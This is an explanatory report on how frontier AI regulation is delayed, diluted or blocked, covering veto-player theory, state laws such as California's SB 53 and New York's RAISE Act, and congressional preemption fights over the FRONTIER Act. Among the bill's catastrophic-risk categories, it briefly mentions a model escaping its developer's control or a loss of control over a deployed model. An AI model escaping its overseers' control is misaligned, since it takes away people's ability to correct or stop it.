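# Where Frontier AI Regulation Can Be Delayed or Blocked

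## What is a veto point, and why do many of them help those who want delay?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules aimed at frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes duties for the makers of general-purpose models. No single person or body in any of these places can create a rule alone. Committees, legislative chambers, a governor or president, an agency and sometimes a judge all have a say, usually one after another.

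A veto point is a step at which somebody can stop a proposed rule even if it gets through every other step. Blocking a rule means that it never takes effect. Opponents may also settle for delay, where the rule takes effect later than planned, or dilution, where it takes effect in a weaker form. The three can overlap (legislators who postpone a law several times may end up repealing it), but they require different amounts of power. An opponent without the votes to block a bill may still be able to slow it down.

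### One imagined rule, from draft to enforcement

A bill in an American state legislature might require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and report serious safety incidents within three days.

A bill starts in a committee, a small group of legislators who specialise in the subject. In many legislatures the chair decides which bills get a hearing, and can block a bill without a vote by never scheduling a hearing for it. Committee members can also bargain, for example by agreeing to advance the bill only if its audit requirement is removed. The bill then goes to the floor, meaning the full chamber, where the leadership controls the calendar. Many state sessions end on fixed dates, so a bill stuck behind other business can run out of time and have to start over. If the bill passes, the other chamber repeats the process with different people. Both chambers have to pass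 identical text, so the less enthusiastic one can hold out for a softer version.

The governor can then sign the bill or veto it, and legislators usually need a supermajority to override a veto. A credible veto threat may be enough to make them soften the text beforehand. New York governors can also sign a bill on condition that legislators amend the law afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul got the state's RAISE Act rewritten this way, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

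Even a signed law normally takes effect only months or years later. The gap gives companies time to prepare and opponents time to ask for a postponement or a rewrite. Reopening a law can also make it stricter. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview, for example, lists a ban on "nudification" apps that lawmakers added through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

Many laws also leave the details to rulemaking, in which an agency drafts rules, takes public comments and then issues a final version. An agency with too few staff, or with a new head who dislikes the law, can take years to finish or write the rules narrowly. How much this step matters depends on the statute. New York's law gives an office in its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, as Cooley points out, while California's grants no similar power.

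Last, a company or trade association can sue. It might argue that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, or that the law conflicts with federal law. A judge who finds the argument strong enough can issue a preliminary injunction, an order that stops enforcement while the case continues, so even a lawsuit that eventually fails can delay the law. A court can also strike down one section, such as an audit requirement, and leave the rest in force.

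### What seven steps do to the odds

Suppose our bill has a probability of 0.8 of getting through each of those seven steps, and suppose the steps are independent, so that success at one tells us nothing about the next. The chance of getting through all of them is

0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21.

A bill with a 0.8 chance of passing each of seven independent steps has an overall chance of 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21, so it fails about four times in five. Opponents need to block only one step. If they put all their effort into one committee and cut the chance there to 0.4, the overall chance halves to 0.8⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 0.10. Supporters gain much less from concentrating on one step because the bill must still pass the other six. Even if they make one step certain, the overall chance rises only to 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

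These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. In real legislatures, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, because one party may control both chambers and the governor's office, or a public scandal may make everyone keen to act. Suppose that half the time the political mood is good and each step has a 0.95 chance, and half the time it is bad and each step has a 0.65 chance. The average for any one step is still 0.8, but the chance of passing all seven is now about 37%. In the extreme case, where all seven steps always go the same way, the chance is 80%, and the extra steps don't lower it.

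Success at one step can also make success at another less likely. A concession that wins over a cautious committee may lose the votes of members who wanted a stronger bill, and an industry that loses in the legislature may fight harder in court. In such cases the true figure is below 21%, so 21% is not an estimate for any actual bill. However the steps are correlated, adding a compulsory step never raises a given bill's overall chance of success, and that chance is never higher than its chance at the hardest step.

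Delaying regulation is even easier than blocking it. The steps come in sequence, so a six-month wait at one can hold up all the later ones. Causing that wait doesn't require a majority at any step, since a crowded calendar or a judge's request for another round of briefs is enough.

### Why rules come out weaker

The arithmetic above treats the bill as fixed, but its sponsors can rewrite it to win over whoever is standing in the way. To do that, they need to know what each of those people wants, which is where the best-known theory in this area starts. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines veto players as the individual or collective actors who have to agree before the status quo can change. Some get their veto from a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate, and others from party politics, like the parties in a coalition government. The set of policies that can replace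 the existing one is called the "winset" of the status quo. It shrinks as veto players become more numerous, further apart in what they want and more united internally. When it is small, no large change is possible, which Tsebelis calls policy stability.

For example, imagine that all possible AI rules are scored for strictness from 0 to 10, and the status quo is at 1. Three veto players have ideal scores of 3, 5 and 8, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) makes the same assumption about preferences.

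The player at 3 is two points from the status quo at 1, so the strictest rule she will accept is 5, two points past her ideal. By the same reasoning, the player at 5 would accept a rule as strict as 9, and the player at 8 would go up to the top of the scale. All three have to agree, so nothing stricter than 5 can pass. If a fourth player who prefers 2 must also agree, the cap falls to 3, because he is only one point from the status quo. In general, if *s* is the status quo and *p* is the ideal of the most reluctant player who still wants some tightening, the cap is 2*p* − *s*.

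In this example, a sponsor who wanted an 8 still gets a law, but a much weaker one. A bill is blocked outright only when some veto player prefers the status quo or wants even laxer rules. A veto player who wants even slightly tighter rules can agree to a deal, though only on mild terms. This is a good reason to expect more dilution than the word "block" suggests.

The same model shows why counting veto points is not enough. If a player who prefers 4 joins the original three, the cap stays at 5, because the player at 3 was already harder to please. Tsebelis says that the others have "absorbed" such a player. A second chamber with the same majority and views as the first may add little besides time, but one reluctant governor can change the outcome.

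The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. If the player at 8 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the original three-member group, she will offer 5, whereas the player at 3 would offer 3. Once the player at 2 has joined, the player at 8 can get no more than 3 even when she makes the offer. Tsebelis concludes more generally that control of the agenda matters less when there is little room for change.

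Real bargaining is messier because legislators can trade one part of a law for another, for example a shorter deadline for incident reports in return for smaller fines, and because they misjudge each other. Some supporters would also rather have no bill this year than a weak one that reduces the pressure for stronger rules, so a bill can fail even though a deal was available.

### The status quo, whoever likes it

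Veto players who make a law hard to pass can also make it hard to repeal. Suppose a rule with a strictness of 4 has become law, and the veto players are again at 3, 5 and 8. The player at 3 wants to loosen it a little, but the other two want it stricter and refuse. The player at 3 refuses to tighten it, so the rule stays at 4.

Tsebelis declines to say whether policy stability is good or bad, because that depends on what one thinks of the existing policy. He gives the example of public budgets, where having many veto players preserves high deficits in a country used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in a country used to low ones, such as Switzerland. For most of the short history of frontier AI, there have been few or no specific rules, so veto points have mostly favoured developers who preferred that. But parts of the industry want new legislation, above all a federal law to override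 the states, and it has to get through the same steps. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

When legislators can't easily agree, they can't easily pass a new law to correct an agency or a court. Tsebelis therefore expects bureaucrats and judges to matter more in the United States than in Britain, where a single governing party can usually pass such a law. He ordinarily leaves courts out of his count of veto players, so a list of the people who must agree to pass an AI law will miss some of the people who can later stop it.

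### Choosing where to fight

A venue is any institution that can make an authoritative decision on an issue, such as a committee, agency or court. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put venues at the centre of their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, which tries to explain why American policy barely moves for years and then changes suddenly. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), the book argues that a small circle of officials and interest groups often keeps control of an issue by making it look technical or dull. Groups outside the circle then go "venue shopping", looking for a friendlier audience in a different committee, level of government or court. If this works, more people get involved, they see the issue in a new way, and the circle's control can collapse.

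In its original form, venue shopping was largely a way for outsiders to bring about change. Defenders of the status quo can do it too, and their success depends on which venues exist. The classic evidence comes from *Political Arenas* (Immergut 1990), which compared attempts in France, Switzerland and Sweden to expand public health insurance and restrict private medical practice. Doctors with private patients opposed these plans in all three countries. Swedish doctors had the least political success, even though well over 90% of them belonged to a single association, as in Switzerland, while French doctors had rival unions and far lower membership. Swiss opponents could use referendums, and French opponents had an unstable parliament that passed very little. Swedish doctors had no comparable venue for most of the period.

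Immergut concluded that there are "veto points within political systems and not veto groups within societies". This is a broad claim to base on one profession in three countries. Still, the doctors wanted much the same thing in each country, and the best-organised did not do best, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbies win because they are strong. Swiss doctors also used the prospect of a referendum to win concessions from the government, so the same veto point served to weaken legislation as well as to block it.

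Money affects who can use the available venues. *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints* (Gause and Lorenz, 2024) examined more than a million US federal lobbying disclosures from 2008 to 2016. Groups with many lobbyists on an issue more often lobbied Congress and the executive branch at once, while groups with few tended to pick the branch their allies controlled. This suggests that an additional venue is more useful to an organisation that has the resources to lobby in all of them. However, the study doesn't cover courts or state legislatures, and it shows where groups lobby, not whether they win. Groups also don't plan every move. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change* (Pralle, 2003), a study of Canadian forest campaigners, found that the choice of venue can be more experimental than venue-shopping theory implies.

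More venues can also give supporters of a rule more chances to pass it. Our imagined bill has to pass all seven steps, but supporters can try any of the fifty state legislatures. If ten states each have an independent 10% chance of passing a frontier law, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, give the example of the American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars. It grew largely out of legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

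### The frontier laws, and what preemption would do to them

Something similar has happened with AI. California acted first, New York rewrote its law to match much of California's, and Illinois followed with a closely similar law that adds an audit requirement. The EU developed its rules separately.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
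| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Same thresholds as California | Similar framework and model reports; incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement with the regulator | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | Similar framework and reports; internal whistleblower channels; an independent outside audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
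| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

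A state law of this kind can reach well beyond the state. DLA Piper (2026) observes that once a developer has published a safety report for one state, everyone else can read it too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with the EU, where comparable disclosures go to regulators. By the summer of 2026, the firm was describing the three state laws as a de facto national standard (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

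Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is therefore what opponents of these state laws most want. The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can override state statutes expressly, or it can pass a law that state rules contradict or obstruct and leave courts to decide which rules are preempted. The wording matters because a federal law that sets a floor allows stricter state laws, while one that sets a ceiling overrides them. Congress could also forbid states to regulate some aspect of AI without creating a federal rule to replace theirs. States can preempt their own cities' laws in the same way, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois act does so by reserving AI regulation to the state.

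The White House has urged Congress to preempt state AI laws, but Cooley advised companies in 2026 that the California and New York laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act. Preemption appeals to opponents of state regulation because a single federal law could settle what would otherwise take fifty separate contests. But that law would have to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and defenders of state laws would need to block it at only one of those stages.

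## Where do AI bills stall in Congress?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a law regulating frontier AI developers nor one overriding state regulation of them. Members had tried to do both, but their attempts stalled at different points, including in House committees and in closed negotiations over a defence bill.

### Eight committees for one draft

House rules give each committee jurisdiction over certain topics. Energy and Commerce handles consumer protection and communications, for instance, and Science, Space and Technology handles federal research. A bill that covers several topics can go to several committees, and any of them can delay action on the part it receives.

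The broadest bipartisan AI proposal of 2026 ran into this problem before it was formally introduced. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House Republican Policy Committee, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require companies that make the most powerful models and have over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and have licensed auditors check compliance every six months. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, the draft would bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are built. Other parts dealt with workforce research, AI-assisted fraud and school programmes.

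*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if it had been filed as one bill. The draft was instead split into eleven bills, and each went to the committee responsible for its subject. The bills assigned to Science cleared that committee over the summer. Saxena gives eleven both as the number that cleared Science and as the total for all committees, so the number for Science may be lower. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

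The frontier rules went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. Even this narrower bill was referred to two committees, Energy and Commerce and additionally Science, for a period that the Speaker would decide later, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte hoped for an Energy and Commerce hearing in November and said members could recombine the pieces into a single bill in time for a December floor vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), dated 29 November, recounts the bill's progress and mentions its introduction and a rewrite then under way, but no hearing or vote.

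Splitting a bill lets the easy parts advance, but it also removes some of the reasons to vote for the hard part. A member who cares mainly about research grants can now support those and ignore the fight over state law. The sponsors did, however, keep their central trade of new federal duties for developers in exchange for limits on the states in one bill.

### The Speaker's calendar

In the House, the Speaker and other majority leaders control the floor calendar and the Rules Committee, which usually sets the terms of debate. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to cancel a planned recess and vote on AI safeguards. They could not compel him to do so. Members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that requires 218 signatures, more than twice the number of members who joined the request.

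The House did pass a data centre bill that day, the Ratepayer Protection Act, by 417 votes to 3, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would direct state regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Leaders lose little by scheduling a bill that almost everyone supports, whereas a vote on preemption would have divided both parties seven weeks before an election.

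### Sixty votes in the Senate

The Ratepayer Protection Act then stalled in the Senate, where Democrats blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast. A minority can block most bills because Senate rules let members prolong debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. To end debate, 60 of the 100 senators must vote for a motion called cloture. The report doesn't identify the type of vote, but the result fits a cloture motion that fell three votes short.

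A divided Senate could still assemble 60 votes for major legislation affecting the AI industry. On 20 November it voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up approvals of projects on federal land, including data centres and renewable energy. Fourteen Democrats and one independent joined most Republicans, and two members of each party wrote the bill, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). The House was debating it on 1 December. The bill would make building easier, so the vote is only weak evidence of how senators would vote on safety duties for developers.

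Supporters of preemption faced the same 60-vote threshold in 2025. Republicans had 53 senators, so an ordinary preemption bill needed votes from at least seven Democrats. Supporters looked for a bill that could pass without them.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

Supporters of a ban on enforcing state AI laws put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending package central to President Trump's agenda. Congress was handling the bill through reconciliation, a procedure for budget legislation that limits Senate debate and so allows a bill to pass with a simple majority. The House version included a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban had some exceptions but set up no federal rules to replace the state ones.

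Reconciliation has its own obstacle, the Byrd rule. Any senator can object to a provision that doesn't change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on them is only incidental to another purpose. The provision then needs 60 votes to stay in the bill. A plain ban on state AI laws was clearly open to this objection. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding under the federal broadband programme (BEAD). The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted this approach.

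The moratorium had avoided the filibuster and survived the Byrd rule, but senators can still amend a reconciliation bill just before the final vote, and a simple majority can remove a provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Cruz and then abandoned the deal. She forced a vote on removing the whole provision, which the Senate approved 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025.

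The margin exaggerates how many senators objected to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and once the deal had collapsed, the moratorium's other supporters had little to gain from casting an unpopular vote they would lose. Still, the provision lacked even the simple majority that reconciliation required. Republican leaders also had no votes to spare on the larger package, which passed the Senate later that day only because the vice president broke a tie. Delaying the package to save the moratorium would have put the president's main legislation at risk.

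### The defence bill

Members can also get around the ordinary process by attaching an AI measure to a must-pass bill, such as the defence authorisation bill that Congress passes every year. Members who dislike the measure usually have to accept it or vote against the whole bill. The measure doesn't need its own committee approval or floor time, but the people who negotiate the final text must agree to include it. These are mainly the leaders of the two armed services committees and of both parties in each chamber, who have good reason to refuse anything that could reduce support for the defence bill.

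In November 2025 Trump and House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into that year's defence bill. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December. Broadband Breakfast counted this as the administration's second failed attempt that year to get preemption into legislation. Trump turned to an executive order a few days later.

A year later, supporters of tighter rules also tried to use the defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add limits on AI chip exports to the fiscal 2027 bill. One proposal would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Speaker Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, a kind of agreement between the parties that preemption had lacked in 2025.

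### From a moratorium to a trade

The White House tried again on 20 March 2026, proposing a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. The framework has no legal force, so members of Congress still have to turn it into a bill and get that bill through every step. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed the framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, called it "light on protection", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

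Obernolte and Trahan's June draft offered opponents of preemption more in return than the 2025 moratorium, which had no federal safety rules. The draft combined a shorter, narrower freeze with audits and penalties, and states would keep their power to regulate how people and businesses use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt California's law on disclosing training data, while the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft itself did not distinguish between the two terms.

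Many who wanted federal safety rules still objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance.

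The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and then narrowed the preemption clause. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has since called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in an endorsement printed in *What They’re Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In this case, the slow process in Congress weakened the preemption and won over some of its critics.

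The four versions of preemption differ in what they would take from the states:

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| House version of the budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Three years, unless Congress renews it |
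| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | No expiry date in the preemption section |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal act | Full text not released by 29 November |

### What Section 9(b) would do

The preemption clause of the July bill is Section 9(b). Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no state or local government could adopt or enforce a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

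- transparency, meaning disclosures about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, tests for them and describes its models in relation to them;
- outside auditing and verification, including demands that a developer give an assessor access to its model or training data;
- reports to government about safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or a loss of control over a deployed model.

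The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that Section 9 targets laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Most of the main duties in those laws fall within the three areas, but whistleblower protection is not listed. States could also keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own AI purchases.

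Some of the wording would probably be disputed in court. The clause covers only "new" obligations, and a state could argue that a duty already in force is not new. The summary's list of targets is evidence against that reading, as is the ban on enforcing such laws, not just adopting them.

The definition of a developer is a larger problem for the states. Section 9 applies to anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, except companies that only deploy one. The bill's duties apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the duty to publish a safety framework starts at a higher tier based on revenue and spending. Read literally, Section 9 would stop a state from requiring catastrophic-risk disclosures from smaller developers, even though the bill requires none from them. The Commerce Department could widen this gap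 by issuing a rule that raises the federal thresholds.

Late federal rules could create another gap, in which neither the state laws nor their federal replacements apply to developers. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write several of the necessary rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supported the bill overall, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

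In exchange for the relief, developers would take on some federal duties stronger than those in the state laws. The largest developers would have to let an independent organisation with access to unredacted records continuously assess their safety measures. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding of risk. A developer opposed to all regulation might therefore prefer the state laws to this bill, while one mainly worried about following different rules in fifty states might accept it.

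On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan published a new outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. For example, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were seven days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's more lenient 15-day deadline would be preempted.

Comparing whole laws is harder. A state might set a shorter deadline but define an incident more narrowly, so that developers report faster but less often. Courts could disagree about whether to compare each duty or the law as a whole, unless Congress settled it in the text.

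The change also affects who has a reason to support the bill. Under a floor, a nationwide developer would still have to meet the strictest state requirement on each point, so it would gain little of the uniformity the industry had asked for. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said the real question was whether the country would have "a harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC argued at the same event that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which could produce a common standard without broad preemption. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes a Republican opponent of broad preemption, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was objecting to the three-year freeze in the June draft, which is not in Section 9.

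Obernolte had not agreed to the rewrite by the end of November. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan might go ahead without him and that the rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

### Starting again in January

The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed expires then. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and a new committee referral. The bills that cleared the Science Committee in the summer will have to clear it again. Members keep what they learned from the negotiations, but nobody has to honour a bargain made in the old Congress.

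The deadline affects bargaining long before it arrives. A party that expects to gain seats has less reason to settle early because it may get better terms later. In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main basis for legislation. Trahan's November rewrite moved her bill closer to what Democratic critics of preemption wanted.

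Lau and colleagues put the incoming majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
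| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Each Democrat who defects raises the number of Republicans needed at the last three steps, and Democrats could disagree on how far a bill should go. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which go far beyond the disclosure and audits in the FRONTIER Act. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports her proposal and the possibility that Trump would veto sweeping legislation.

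Congress can override a presidential veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A frontier bill would need just four Republican senators if Trump were willing to sign it, but 42 Republicans across the two chambers if he weren't. His position therefore matters more than the filibuster. Democrats could in principle abolish the 60-vote requirement, because it is a Senate rule and not part of the Constitution, but the president could still veto the bill. He could also veto a reconciliation bill, and most safety duties would have trouble complying with the Byrd rule.

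Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill would make a veto riskier for the president, though it wouldn't rule one out. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. The bill had broad support in both parties, and both chambers overrode the veto by wide margins. A contested AI measure could weaken such support for a future bill.

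The same numbers are a bigger obstacle for those who want to preempt state laws without strong federal rules. With 44 senators, Republicans would need 16 Democrats for cloture. In the House they would need more than 40 Democrats and a Democratic Speaker willing to schedule the vote. Trump's signature would be easier to get. If neither side compromises, the state laws will therefore probably stay in force, which suits their defenders better than the industry. A deal is still possible if enough members on both sides prefer some version of the FRONTIER trade to that outcome.

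### The fight over a select committee

Democrats will also take over the committees. Frank Pallone of New Jersey is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is poised to lead Science and has named AI as a priority, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*. In the Senate, The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) lists Maria Cantwell of Washington as the expected chair of Commerce. If the FRONTIER Act returns in its present form, Pallone will be able to decide whether it gets a hearing.

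Some Democrats have considered putting AI under a select committee, a panel that a chamber creates for a particular subject. Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own jurisdictions.

The effect on AI bills would depend on the panel's powers. If it could write legislation and send it to the floor, a broad bill might avoid being divided as the June draft was. But many select committees can only investigate and make recommendations, as the House's existing panel on competition with China does. Such a committee could build expertise and public pressure, but Energy and Commerce, Science and the others would still have to approve the bills, and their chairs might wait for its report before acting. A panel with full legislative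 powers would also give one chair a great deal of control over AI policy, which would help or hurt frontier rules depending on who held the post.

House Democrats will settle the question in the rules package that the House adopts when it convenes in January. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) describes this process. Senators have discussed a joint committee with the House. Chris Van Hollen, who backs the idea, lost the race for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't said whether he supports it.

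## How are state AI bills weakened or stopped before they become law?

State legislators have been more willing than Congress to vote for frontier AI rules. In California and New York, the hardest step was getting the governor's signature. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill in 2024. In 2025, sponsors gave up many of the strictest provisions in two other bills, one in California just before the final vote and one in New York six months after the final vote.

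### The suspense file and the last week of a session

A California bill first goes to a policy committee, which examines its substance, and then to an appropriations committee if it would cost the state money. The process repeats in the other chamber. Each appropriations committee keeps a list of costly bills called the suspense file. In the Assembly, the usual threshold is $150,000 a year. Frontier AI bills tend to end up on the list because a new oversight office or reporting system costs money. Twice a year, the chair announces the result for every bill on the list, often hundreds in one sitting, with no testimony and little explanation. Committee leaders decide the results in private beforehand, so outsiders can rarely tell who blocked a bill or whether cost was the real reason.

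The committee can also pass a bill with amendments. In August 2024, Assembly Appropriations passed a weaker version of SB 1047, a frontier safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The amendments removed a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes.

Sponsors can rewrite a bill even later. California requires the final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote, so people outside the talks may have only a few days to react.

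### What Newsom objected to in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, set up cybersecurity protections and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an independent auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarizes the bill in detail in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of Wiener's next bill.

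Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million and then $30 million.

AI companies disagreed about the bill. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*), as did Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported it. After the August changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

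Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He gave two main objections in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). First, the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But Newsom rejected the view that California should leave regulation to the federal government, and he said the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

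Legislators could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than four decades.

Newsom's objection to size thresholds doesn't fully explain his veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold along with a revenue test. The new law demanded much less of the developers it covered. A crude threshold is easier to defend when developers above it must publish documents than when they face audits and a possible ban on release. Newsom may have reasoned this way, since he had complained about strict standards for basic uses, but that is an inference.

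### How SB 53 lost its audits

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. In June 2025 it recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The July version of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

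On 5 September, about a week before the session was due to end, Wiener narrowed the bill again:

- The independent audits that were to begin in 2030 disappeared.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost a proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology would make recommendations to legislators instead.
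- Contractors, such as outside testers and auditors, lost whistleblower protection.
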